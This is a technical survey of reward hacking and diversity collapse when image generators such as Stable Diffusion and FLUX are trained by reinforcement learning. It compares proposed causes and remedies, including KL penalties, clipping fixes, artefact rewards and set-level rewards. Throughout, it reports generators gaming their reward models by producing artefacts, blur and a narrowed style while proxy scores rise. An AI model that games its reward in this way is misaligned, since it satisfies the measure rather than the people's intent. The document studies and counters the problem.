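Flow-GRPO normally trains with a KL penalty, which *Flow-GRPO* (2025) describes as easy to compute. The method also clips each update, but clipping cannot replace the penalty because it limits how far the generator moves from its previous version, not from the reference model. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that clipping has no effect when every update uses images from the current generator.

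He and colleagues ran the method without the penalty on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In one run the reward was the accuracy of the text in the image, as read by a program. In another it was the GenEval score. They then scored the images with reward models that were not used in training. They also repeated both runs without dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation.

| Generator | Score trained on | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
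|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 5.07 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 9.70 |
| Text, 600 steps | 0.93 | 4.67 | 21.82 | 0.61 | 8.11 |
| Text, no division | 0.92 | 4.88 | 22.05 | 0.68 | 8.32 |
| GenEval, 2,000 steps | 0.95 | 4.80 | 21.92 | 0.73 | 6.73 |
| GenEval, no division | 0.94 | 4.91 | 22.06 | 0.79 | 6.91 |

The scores used in training rose sharply, while all four scores not used in training fell below their starting values. Sample images had blurred backgrounds, noise and ripples beside sharp edges. The images also became less varied, which He and colleagues say Flow-GRPO had already reported as a consequence of hacking.

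The outside scores share some weaknesses, as reward models often do, but the sample images support them. It is less certain that these generators are worse overall, because someone who needs a legible shop sign might accept a blurred street behind it, and the comparison did not include human ratings that could answer the question.

### Competing explanations

The most general explanation is that training leads the diffusion model to produce images unlike those the reward model was trained on, so the reward scores become unreliable. To find such images, He and colleagues compared each image's rank within its batch under the proxy reward with its rank under ImageReward and the aesthetic score. Images that the proxy ranked far higher than the other two did scored very low on further measures. Applying the KL penalty to only the most suspect images, roughly a tenth of the total, prevented most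 of the damage.

These findings show that disagreement between scores is a useful warning, but they don't show that the images were unfamiliar. A program that only reads text would give a high score to an ugly picture with clear lettering, even if its developers had used many similar pictures to build it. The disagreement may come from qualities that the proxy doesn't measure. He and colleagues treat rule-based rewards separately, as scores that check only a few attributes. Unfamiliar images are a more plausible explanation for failures with learned preference scores, such as those that Ban and colleagues saw with PickScore.

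A second explanation applies to methods that backpropagate through the reward. Following a classifier's gradient can reveal adversarial perturbations, which are pixel changes that alter the classifier's answer but are too small for a person to notice. DRaFT follows a reward's gradient in much the same way, but changes the generator's weights instead of the pixels. For example, Clark and colleagues rewarded pictures of one animal, such as a mouse, when a classifier labelled them as cats. The trained generator added cat-like textures but left the animal's shape mostly unchanged.

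That experiment shows that gradient training can exploit a network's errors when the reward is designed to favour doing so, but not that it is more prone to hacking than reinforcement learning. DDPO produced the mislabelled turtles without access to LLaVA's gradients. Clark and colleagues report that their method raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, so after equal training time it will have optimised the reward much further. A fair test would compare images from the two methods at the same proxy reward. Lamba and colleagues mention the risk of optimising an imperfect reward directly, but that risk alone does not distinguish gradient methods from reinforcement learning.

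The third explanation is that GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, because it calculates advantages by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores in a group. Four images with scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.02 get the same advantages as four with scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, whose standard deviation is 100 times larger. If the differences between nearly identical images are mostly error in the reward model, training responds to that error as strongly as it would to real differences in quality. Dividing the reward by a small standard deviation also has roughly the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty's coefficient, β, by that standard deviation, so the penalty is weakest where the scores are least informative.

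Removing this division hardly changed the trained scores and improved every outside score in the table. In the text run, it recovered about half of the loss in the aesthetic score but only 13 per cent of the loss in HPSv3. In the GenEval run, it recovered 6 per cent of the HPSv3 loss. Small standard deviations therefore seem to worsen hacking but not to be its main cause, at least in these two runs. They also cannot explain the DRaFT results, because DRaFT does not compare images in groups.

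Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, propose a rival diagnosis. Reinforcement learning usually gives every denoising step the same final reward. Early steps work on a picture that is mostly noise, and late steps can change only details. Yan and colleagues argue that repeating one reward across such different steps encourages shortcuts, and they call this the fundamental cause of reward hacking. Their method, stage-guided optimisation, changes the reward during denoising:

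- In the early steps it rewards moving away from the initial noise.
- In the middle steps it uses the preference reward, plus a bonus for exploring when the match with the prompt is improving.
- In the late steps it rewards staying close to the original model's output.

Researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until the aesthetic score was near 6.0, up from 5.51, and compared the results on 12 other automatic measures. Matching the aesthetic scores makes the comparison fairer than giving each method equal training. With DDPO, the ImageReward score fell from 0.916 to 0.897 and the PickScore from 21.29 to 20.99. With stage-guided optimisation, they rose to 0.998 and 21.56, and the method came first or second on all 12 measures.

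The results support the method more than its diagnosis of reward hacking. The method's late-stage reward keeps the generator close to the original model, which could reduce hacking whatever the cause. A separate test with PickScore as the reward also casts doubt on the importance of timing. Adding an exploration bonus at every stage raised the aesthetic score from the baseline's 5.31 to 5.67, and using only the middle-stage reward raised it to 5.73. Most of that gain seems to come from the added bonus rather than from matching rewards to stages.

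DDPO's basic update multiplies the final reward by the gradient of each denoising step's log-probability and sums the results. The expected value of this sum is the gradient of the expected final reward. Using the same reward at every step makes individual updates noisy, which can slow training and affect which high-scoring images the generator reaches first. But it does not change which images score highest, and it cannot introduce errors into the reward.

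Other work on rewards for individual steps is inconclusive. TDPO-R, a 2024 method based on a similar diagnosis, uses a second network to estimate a reward for each step and periodically resets some of that network's neurons. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, the version without resets had the lowest ImageReward, HPSv2 and CLIP scores of all the methods trained. This evidence is weak because the developers of a competing method ran the test, but it suggests that per-step rewards alone are not enough.

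In *PAST* (2026), the same team, Yan, Peng and colleagues, added a reward for moving quickly away from the initial noise and ended denoising early when the image seemed finished. This cut the time DDPO needed to reach an aesthetic score of 6 from 6.67 hours to 2.22. However, when both methods had reached an aesthetic score of 6.50 and ran all their denoising steps, the differences were small: 21.84 against 21.72 on PickScore, and 1.01 against 1.00 on ImageReward. The more frequent feedback made training faster but did little to improve the images at a given proxy reward.

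### Artefacts that reward models miss

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of hacking under different rewards. The team trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model, which builds an image one small coded piece at a time. Because Janus-Pro is not a diffusion model, its behaviour in training applies to diffusion models only by analogy.

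Hong and colleagues used four reward settings: HPS, a preference score; Grounding DINO, an object detector used to check whether the requested objects are present; ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model used to rate how well the image matches the prompt; and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. They trained for about 3,000 steps and tracked eight scores throughout.

Each reward mainly improved the scores most like itself. Training with HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the measures of whether the right objects were present and matched the prompt. Training with Grounding DINO or ORM raised those measures but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of image quality. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, which no run used as a reward, did not rise consistently in any setting. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images were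 still oversaturated. With HPS alone, the tracked scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. If these included HPS, the collapse was a breakdown of training rather than reward hacking, because the proxy reward stays high during hacking.

The images had different faults depending on the reward. HPS produced garish colours, while Grounding DINO and ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects. But all four settings also produced structural artefacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

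To find out why the rewards did not discourage such faults, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, and people had marked one as having artefacts and the other as free of them. A reward was counted as correct on a pair if it scored the clean image higher, and as half correct if it scored the two equally.

| Reward | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
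|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The accuracy column does not distinguish ties from preferences for the damaged image. ORM and Grounding DINO tied on about 70 per cent of the pairs and were usually right on the rest, so they mostly fail to penalise artefacts. The aesthetic score preferred the damaged image in 58 per cent of pairs, so training on it could actively encourage artefacts. HPS performed close to chance. These results are relevant to diffusion models because their developers use several of the same rewards, although the artefacts in diffusion images may be different.

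Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward as a remedy. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts, and scored the image by dividing the model's probability of answering "no" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They used an automatic procedure to rewrite the question repeatedly, without retraining the model, to improve its answers on about 200 labelled images. They do not make clear whether these images were separate from the 202 test pairs. If they overlapped, 80 per cent is probably too high an estimate for new images.

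Adding ArtifactReward to each of the four settings improved the results on WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as the judge. For the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58 with HPS, from 0.41 to 0.56 with Grounding DINO, from 0.48 to 0.56 with ORM, and from 0.48 to 0.58 with the combined reward. The overall score, which gives most weight to matching the prompt, rose by 0.02 to 0.05. The beauty score fell in the two settings that included HPS, from 0.61 to 0.55 with HPS alone, probably because the colours became less intense. Overall scores also improved in all four settings on a second benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned models as judges.

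The WISE results also complicate the claim that these models had hacked their rewards. The untrained small model scored 0.28 overall, while all four settings scored between 0.33 and 0.38 even without ArtifactReward. They also beat it on realism. If GPT-4o's judgement were taken as the true reward, none of the four would count as hacking under the formal definition. The 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro is a clearer case of hacking. Training it with HPS raised its beauty score but lowered its overall score from 0.469 to 0.451 and its realism from 0.55 to 0.47. Adding ArtifactReward brought the overall score to 0.488 and realism to 0.66. All these judgements come from AI models, and GPT-4o has agreed only moderately with people on images from recent generators, so human ratings could either strengthen or weaken the evidence of hacking.

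### Measuring the rise and fall

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human labellers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised language models against the proxies. As a language model moved further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, its proxy score kept rising, but its score from the large reward model rose and then fell. This setup let the researchers measure the "true" reward at every stage without collecting human labels, although that reward was a model's score and not human judgement.

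Diffusion researchers have seen parts of this pattern. Clark and colleagues saw images improve and then collapse, and Ban and colleagues saw image quality level off and fall while the preference score kept rising. Yan and colleagues came closer to a full curve. They trained several methods to different aesthetic scores and measured the results at each level. With stage-guided optimisation, the other measures held up well until the aesthetic score reached about 7, then declined slightly. But these measures were automatic and had errors of their own, and the results were plotted against the proxy reward rather than the distance from the reference model.

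Nobody appears to have published a curve of human ratings over a diffusion model's whole training run. One obstacle is cost, since each reliable win rate takes roughly 1,000 independent votes and measuring ten stages of one run would take 10,000. The point at which ratings peak would probably also change with the reward, the generator and β, so a developer could not safely use a stopping point found in one run for another.

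## Diversity collapse

Diversity collapse is the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few styles or compositions, whether or not each image is good. Even a full curve of human ratings would miss it, because raters usually judge one image or one pair at a time and can't see that a generator keeps making much the same picture. A generator that returns the same superb photograph of a golden retriever for every request for a dog has collapsed, but it has not hacked its reward, because the picture is still good.

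A generator can lose variety across seeds, the numbers that fix the starting noise, so that every image for "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door" has the same door, street and camera angle. It can also lose variety of style across prompts, so that prompts for a watercolour, a woodcut and a passport photo all produce images with the same glossy finish. One loss can occur without the other. For example, a generator that made the same image every time for a given prompt, but always in the right style, would still vary its style across prompts.

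Some of the diversity loss may occur before preference training. *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, a 2026 paper, treats diversity collapse as a problem of pretrained flow models such as FLUX.1-dev. A low diversity score for a preference-tuned model is therefore hard to interpret without the reference model's score.

### Collapse under a perfect reward

Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward for every image, and the reference model produces two images equally often, with rewards that differ by 0.1. The optimal generator then produces the better image exp(0.1/β) times as often as the other, which is 2.7 times at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 times at β = 0.01. At the smaller β, users will almost never see the other image, even though the reward contains no error and people may like both images almost equally.

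The same thing happens with more images. Suppose a prompt has 100 equally likely images, with true rewards that rise from 0 to 0.099 in steps of 0.001. The effective number of images is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p log p), which is 100 when all are equally likely and 1 when one image has all the probability.

| β | Average reward | Effective number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.050 | 100 |
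| 0.1 | 0.058 | 96 |
| 0.01 | 0.089 | 27 |
| 0.001 | 0.098 | 2.8 |

Between the last two rows of the table, reward rises by 0.009 and variety falls by nine tenths. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring image, provided that there is only one and the reference model can produce it.

Diversity collapses because the objective averages the scores of single images. No mixture of images can have a higher average score than its best member, so only the KL penalty favours variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument for reinforcement learning in general. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which is not about images, offers a proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse. The proof is compatible with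 this argument because it shows only that every output keeps some probability above zero. An image with a probability of 1 in 22,000 meets that condition, but someone who generates four images will almost never see it.

A reward with many ties should in theory leave more variety, since images with equal rewards keep their relative frequency, but training can still lose it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on toy sequence models with a reward that only distinguished valid from invalid outputs. At β = 0.02, 99.6 per cent of outputs were valid, but their entropy had fallen close to zero.

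Liu, Li and colleagues point to a further cause in the way training samples images. The KL penalty acts only on images the current generator produces. Once the generator stops making some kind of image, that kind no longer appears in the updates, so little pushes the generator to make it again.

### How bias gives the collapse a direction

Optimizing a perfect reward would narrow the outputs for each prompt towards that prompt's best image. Variety across prompts could survive, because the best woodcut would still look like a woodcut. A biased reward can remove this variety too. If a reward model gives glossy images a small bonus regardless of the prompt, a small β magnifies the bonus and moves all the outputs in the same direction, perhaps towards overexposure or a single house style.

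*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu et al., 2025; CVPR 2026) calls this preference mode collapse and classes it as a form of reward hacking. That classification fits when the house style overrides what the user asked for. But a shared style doesn't prove that the reward is wrong. Most raters may like bright, smooth pictures, in which case the reward is accurate on average but still suppresses minority tastes.

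### Measuring variety

Most measures of diversity use a pretrained network to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The simplest measure is the average distance between the embeddings of images made for one prompt. Liu, Li and colleagues compute it on 40 images for each of 40 prompts, using DreamSim, a network tuned on human judgements of visual similarity.

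The average distance between images can understate a severe collapse. Suppose 40 images consist of two unrelated groups of 20 identical copies. About half of all pairs still consist of unrelated images, so the average distance is about half of what it would be for 40 unrelated images. The Vendi score, which applies the effective-number formula to a matrix of similarities, falls from 40 to 2.

Recall measures coverage, the share of the reference model's images that lie close to something the trained generator makes. It can be low even when distance is high. In tests by Liu, Li and colleagues, CADS, a training-free method that perturbs the prompt's embedding during sampling, raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's DreamSim distance from 0.748 to 0.781. But its recall was only 0.66, so about a third of the original model's images had no close match among those made with CADS. None of these measures assesses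 quality, and a generator that produced varied but poor images could score well on distance.

Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench to measure variety that the user explicitly requests. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four properties:

- For identity, prompts specify age, ethnicity, gender and facial features. A face-recognition network computes the average similarity between all the faces, so lower is better.
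- For style, prompts name one of 27 art styles. The score estimates how much of a collection of real paintings the generated images would match as nearest neighbours, relative to a second set of real paintings.
- For layout, prompts ask for two to five objects. A detector finds them, and the score is one minus the average overlap between their positions in different images for the same prompt.
- For tone, prompts ask for particular brightness, contrast or saturation. The score adds up the standard deviations of the three.

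Only DivGenBench's layout score compares images made from the same prompt. A generator that made one faithful image per prompt could do well on the other three scores, so the benchmark mostly measures variety across prompts. A low score also partly reflects failure to follow the prompt, such as not producing dim lighting when the prompt specifies it.

### Correcting the reward model's embedding

Chen and colleagues noticed that HPS-v2.1 gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered picture generated from a minimalist prompt. Adding "realistic" to the reward model's text input lowered the score. Their method, D²-Align, replaces hand-picked words like this with a learned vector.

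HPS-v2.1 scores an image by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the prompt's embedding e. D²-Align adds a vector b to e and subtracts it from e, rescales both results to unit length to get e₊ and e₋, and scores the image against

e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋), with ω = 1.5

The first stage freezes the generator and trains b for 3,000 steps to maximise this new score on the generator's own images. The second stage fixes b and trains the generator on the corrected score for 20 steps by backpropagating through the reward.

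The loss for b contains no human judgement and no measure of variety, so b is not guaranteed to remove a bias. One possible explanation is that fitting b to the untrained generator's images makes the reward favour the kind of images that generator already produces, which would discourage it from changing much during training.

The team trained FLUX.1-dev with several methods, using HPS-v2.1 as the reward. DanceGRPO is a relative of Flow-GRPO, and SRPO is a reward-gradient method.

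| Generator | HPS-v2.1 | Identity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO achieved the highest rewards but reduced diversity on every measure. Flow-GRPO's style score fell by three quarters. D²-Align's reward gain was about 60 per cent of DanceGRPO's, and it scored higher than the original model on all four diversity measures.

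Twenty evaluators then chose the best of five images for each of 100 prompts, without knowing which model had made each image. They preferred D²-Align's image overall 48.2 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. In a separate comparison of variety, they chose D²-Align for tone in 33.7 per cent of cases, the original model in 26.7, DanceGRPO in 10.3 and Flow-GRPO in 7.7. The evaluators could therefore see the collapse that the automatic scores had measured.

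It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the correction. D²-Align's generator trained for 20 steps and the GRPO generators for 300, and the methods ended at different rewards. A fairer test added the learned vector to DanceGRPO without changing its other settings. The style score rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and the tone score from 0.259 to 0.437, both above the original model's. But HPS-v2.1 reached only 0.319, so most of the gain in the original reward was lost. Some of that gain was probably spurious, since the uncorrected run had also damaged prompt-following. A comparison at equal reward would still be needed to tell whether the correction improves the direction of training or only reduces how far it goes.

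### Rewarding variety within a group

Liu, Li and colleagues' method, DRIFT, leaves the reward model unchanged and modifies GRPO in three ways. For each prompt, it generates twice as many images as the update needs and keeps the most tightly clustered half, as measured by DreamSim. This is meant to protect variety by discarding outliers whose extreme rewards would pull the generator sharply in one direction. DRIFT also adds random noise to the prompt's embedding during training, mostly in the early denoising steps that determine the composition. Finally, it gives each image a bonus equal to its average squared DreamSim distance from the rest of its group, capped to limit the reward for bizarre images.

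The paper includes a theorem that the bonus leaves the optimal generators unchanged. In the argument, the bonus is a sum of changes in diversity between denoising steps, which cancel to leave only the diversity of the final image. The classical result behind the theorem requires this remaining term to be the same for every final state, but it depends on which image the generator makes. If image A has a reward of 1.00 and image B has 0.95, a bonus of 0.10 for B alone puts B ahead. If the bonus did leave the optimum unchanged, it would also preserve the collapse that Liu, Li and colleagues found there. The case for DRIFT therefore rests on its experiments.

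They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 45 animal names and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on more complex prompts. These results use PickScore as the reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. GARDO, which weights advantages by diversity, and DiverseGRPO are rival methods.

| Method | SD 1.5: distance | Recall | PickScore | SD 3.5: distance | Recall | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.748 | 1.000 | 0.27 | 0.647 | 1.000 | 0.17 |
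| GRPO | 0.380 | 0.199 | 0.59 | 0.376 | 0.069 | 0.74 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.415 | 0.295 | 0.55 | 0.401 | 0.083 | 0.74 |
| GARDO | 0.457 | 0.267 | 0.62 | 0.444 | 0.139 | 0.85 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.450 | 0.274 | 0.65 | 0.440 | 0.127 | 0.86 |
| DRIFT | 0.570 | 0.297 | 0.92 | 0.469 | 0.172 | 0.91 |

DRIFT kept 76 per cent of Stable Diffusion 1.5's DreamSim distance, against 51 per cent for plain GRPO. DRIFT trains on DreamSim distance, so this comparison favours it. On recall, which it does not train on, it matched GRPO plus a KL penalty, although its PickScore was much higher. All the trained generators had lost most of the original range. Liu, Li and colleagues claim only to reduce collapse. They also measure alignment with the same reward they train on, so the high PickScores may include some over-optimisation.

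The KL penalty's weak effect is unsurprising, because its β of 0.001 was too small to preserve much variety. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the exact formula would turn a reward difference of 0.01 into odds of 22,000 to 1. That figure is only a rough guide, because GRPO rescales rewards and stops long before the optimum.

It may also be possible to restore diversity after a model has collapsed. *ReNFT* (2026) trains a collapsed Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium model for 50 more steps and reports that the model recovers diversity while retaining its reward.

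### Scoring a whole set of images

A more fundamental remedy is to give the reward to a set. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) did this by scoring small batches for fairness and diversity. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, an ICML 2026 paper, instead reward a set for resembling real images. They use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which summarises each set of embeddings by its mean μ and covariance Σ:

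FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

With a single feature, FID reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator that always produces an image at 0 has an FID of 1, while one that matches the full spread has an FID of 0. A single-image score that peaked at 0 would rank the first generator higher.

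FID is normally a single score computed over about 50,000 images, so it is a poor measure of any particular image. Li and colleagues therefore keep a pool of 5,000 generated images, replace 50 at random with new ones of the same classes, and recompute the FID. The 50 new images share the negative of that FID as their reward, so training reinforces the batches that lower the FID most. They regenerate the pool every 10 steps.

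After 450 steps, the FID of SiT, a flow-based generator, was down from 8.30 to 5.77. A distance computed with a different network, DINOv2, also fell, so the improvement was not specific to the network behind FID. Recall fell from 0.753 to 0.726, while coverage, a related measure, rose from 0.870 to 0.895. Variety thus stayed roughly constant, and much of the improvement came from more realistic images. For EDM2, a family of diffusion models, the team used the same reward only to choose weights for averaging eight saved versions of a model. This lowered the smallest model's FID from 3.74 to 3.52.

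These generators take one of ImageNet's fixed class labels, not a written prompt. The study's only human-preference reward, ImageReward, served as the single-image comparison. Training SiT on it raised the FID to 34.26 and produced images that resembled one another and had rainbow patterns. Li and colleagues did not test a set-level reward based on human preferences, or any set-level reward on text prompts. They note that open-ended prompts provide no class labels from which to build a representative pool. Another difficulty is that ordinary training already aims to match real data, including the dull pictures that preference training is supposed to make rarer. A developer would have to decide how much of the data's variety to keep.

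### Does the user want variety?

Someone who needs one picture might reasonably prefer a generator that always makes the best one. Much of the reference model's variety consists of worse images, which users don't miss. For a plain product photo, uniform results may even be an advantage.

A prompt rarely states everything the user has in mind. Suppose each image from a varied generator has an independent 30 per cent chance of matching the user's intention, while a collapsed generator produces the same image every time, with a 50 per cent chance of a match. The collapsed generator is better for a user who looks at one image. With four images, the varied generator succeeds 76 per cent of the time, while the collapsed generator's success rate stays at 50 per cent. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) builds on this idea by training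 for the best of K images instead of the average.

Users could also get variety by writing a longer prompt or naming a style. This counters collapse across seeds, as long as the generator still follows the prompt. In Chen and colleagues' examples, the GRPO-trained models produced nearly identical faces for differently described people and did not follow requests for black and white. Collapse across prompts is therefore more serious, because rewording the prompt no longer helps.

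Developers need variety too. When the images in a group are nearly identical, GRPO learns mostly from the reward's errors. A reward model also learns almost nothing about what people like from a preference pair whose two images are nearly the same.

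## Limiting how far the model moves

The usual defence against reward hacking is to keep the generator close to the reference model, which can also slow the loss of variety. The case for it rests on three premises:

- The proxy reward is reliable for images like those the reference model makes.
- The distance between the trained generator and the reference model measures the risk of hacking.
- Penalising that distance therefore prevents hacking.

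Reward models also make mistakes on ordinary images, so the proxy reward isn't fully reliable even near the reference model. PickScore often scores a typical picture higher than a correct one, and a generator can exploit this without moving far. A reward program that counts objects doesn't evaluate the background, even in ordinary images. Staying close to the reference model still helps in that case, because the reference model already draws acceptable backgrounds.

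### Penalties, early stopping and smaller weights

Flow-GRPO's noisy sampler gives the KL penalty a simple form, because each step is Gaussian and the trained and reference models use the same amount of noise. *Flow-GRPO* gives the divergence for one step as

KL = ‖μ − μ_ref‖² / (2σ²Δt)

Here μ and μ_ref are the average next images under the two models, and σ²Δt is the variance of the added noise. Training runs both models on the same noisy image, computes this quantity and subtracts β times the result from the objective. The sum over all steps measures how much the models' whole denoising paths differ. On average it is at least as large as the divergence between their finished images, so the penalty can also discourage changes to the path that don't affect the finished images.

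Early stopping needs no penalty, because the developer saves versions of the generator during training and keeps one from before the images got worse. But the proxy reward doesn't show when the images start to get worse, so the developer needs human ratings or other scores. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) warn in *GRPO-Guard* that stopping early can also leave a generator under-trained.

DRaFT, a method from Clark and colleagues, lets users adjust the size of the weight change after training. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights W and learns a small addition ΔW. Users can then generate images with the weights W + s·ΔW, where s = 0 gives the original model and s = 1 the fully trained one. Trying several values of s takes no further training. But a smaller s reduces useful and harmful changes together, and halving the change in the weights need not halve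 the change in the images.

### Distance and harm

KL measures how unusual the new images are under the reference model, not how bad they are. When He and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for ten objects, about 1 per cent of the images showed the right number. Raising that share to 95 per cent would require a KL divergence of at least 4.2. If a fifth of the same model's images had blurred backgrounds, raising that share to 95 per cent could take a divergence of only 1.3. The penalty could therefore be three times as large for the improvement in counting as for the harmful blurring.

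He and colleagues tested how much the penalty limits learning by training the model to draw one to nine objects, then asking for ten. It succeeded 9 per cent of the time with β = 0.04, 27 per cent with β = 0.01 and 28 per cent without a penalty. The weaker penalty therefore had almost no effect on drawing ten objects, but on the counts used in training, accuracy was 56 per cent with it and 77 per cent without a penalty after the same number of steps.

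A generator can also improve a great deal without a KL penalty and show little sign of hacking. Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (*dFlowGRPO*, 2026) raised a model's GenEval score from 61 to 93 per cent and found no evident hacking on other automatic measures, including in runs without the penalty. They used a discrete flow model, which changes coded pieces of a picture instead of removing continuous noise, so the result may not carry over to diffusion models.

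### Why ordinary clipping fails in flow models

Clipping acts on q, the ratio of a denoising step's new probability to its old one. If the image had a positive advantage, the update stops reinforcing the step once q exceeds 1 + ε. If the advantage was negative, the update stops suppressing the step once q falls below 1 − ε.

Wang and colleagues argue that the upper limit hardly ever takes effect in flow models. Suppose an update moves the average next picture by a distance d, measured in standard deviations of that step's noise. For steps drawn from the old generator, log q follows a normal distribution with mean −d²/2 and standard deviation d. The chance that q exceeds 1 is 48 per cent when d = 0.1, 31 per cent when d = 1 and 2 per cent when d = 4. Updates that make an image more likely therefore rarely reach the upper limit, while those that make it less likely often reach the lower one.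 In a run of Flow-GRPO, Wang and colleagues found no steps above the upper limit and many below the lower one, all at the last denoising step.

They attribute the imbalance to image models using Gaussian steps where language models use word-by-word probabilities, but this explanation is incomplete, because the average of log q is minus a KL divergence in any model and so is negative for language models too. The size of d may matter more, since one update to an image model shifts thousands of numbers at once. The noise also shrinks towards the end of denoising, so the same shift in the picture gives a larger d there.

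GRPO-Guard, their remedy, replaces log q with

σ√Δt · (log q + d²/2)

Adding d²/2 brings the mean back to zero, and multiplying by σ√Δt removes the effect of the step's noise level. GRPO-Guard also reweights the steps so that none dominates training. It reduced the variation in gradient size between steps from about 20-fold in Flow-GRPO to about 2.5-fold.

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of clipping without any KL penalty. The outside score in the table averages HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the untrained generator scores 1. The ordinary runs used Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev.

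| Generator and reward | Reward, ordinary clipping | Reward, GRPO-Guard | Outside score, ordinary clipping | Outside score, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

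GRPO-Guard did better on the outside score in every row, with almost the same trained reward. People who compared 100 pairs of images for each of the GenEval and text tasks also preferred its image quality. Part of the benefit may come from its lower learning rate, which was 0.0001 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with 0.0003 for Flow-GRPO.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the GenEval reward, the outside score still fell by 11 per cent. Even when clipping works as intended, it doesn't limit the total distance from the reference model, and Wang and colleagues accept that their method can't remove hacking that comes from the reward model's own errors. The method can be combined with a KL penalty. The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* reports a further test on the text task, in which a penalty of β = 0.04 greatly slowed Flow-GRPO. Adding GRPO-Guard to the penalty made training faster and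 raised the outside score.

### Penalising only the suspect images

GARDO (He et al., December 2025) is based on the observation that penalizing every image also discourages real improvements. It changes GRPO in three ways.

GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the images with the largest disagreement between scores, as described earlier. An image's disagreement is the share of the batch it beats under the proxy reward minus the average share it beats under the aesthetic score and ImageReward. For example, an image that beats 95 per cent of the batch on GenEval but only 30 and 20 per cent on the other two gets 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. At the start of training, the penalty applies to the tenth of the images with the largest disagreement. GARDO raises that share by a tenth when the average disagreement exceeds its recent maximum, and lowers it by a tenth when the average falls below its recent minimum.

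GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever their KL divergence passes a small threshold, and otherwise every 100 steps. These resets weaken the constraint that keeps the generator close to the original model. If the penalty applied to all images and training reached the optimum before each reset, n rounds would give p_ref · exp(nr/β), the same generator as a single round with β/n. Twenty rounds at β = 0.04 would therefore be equivalent to one round at β = 0.002. Real training stops well short of the optimum each time, but the method does not limit the total distance from the original model. GARDO relies instead on disagreement between scores to identify dangerous changes.

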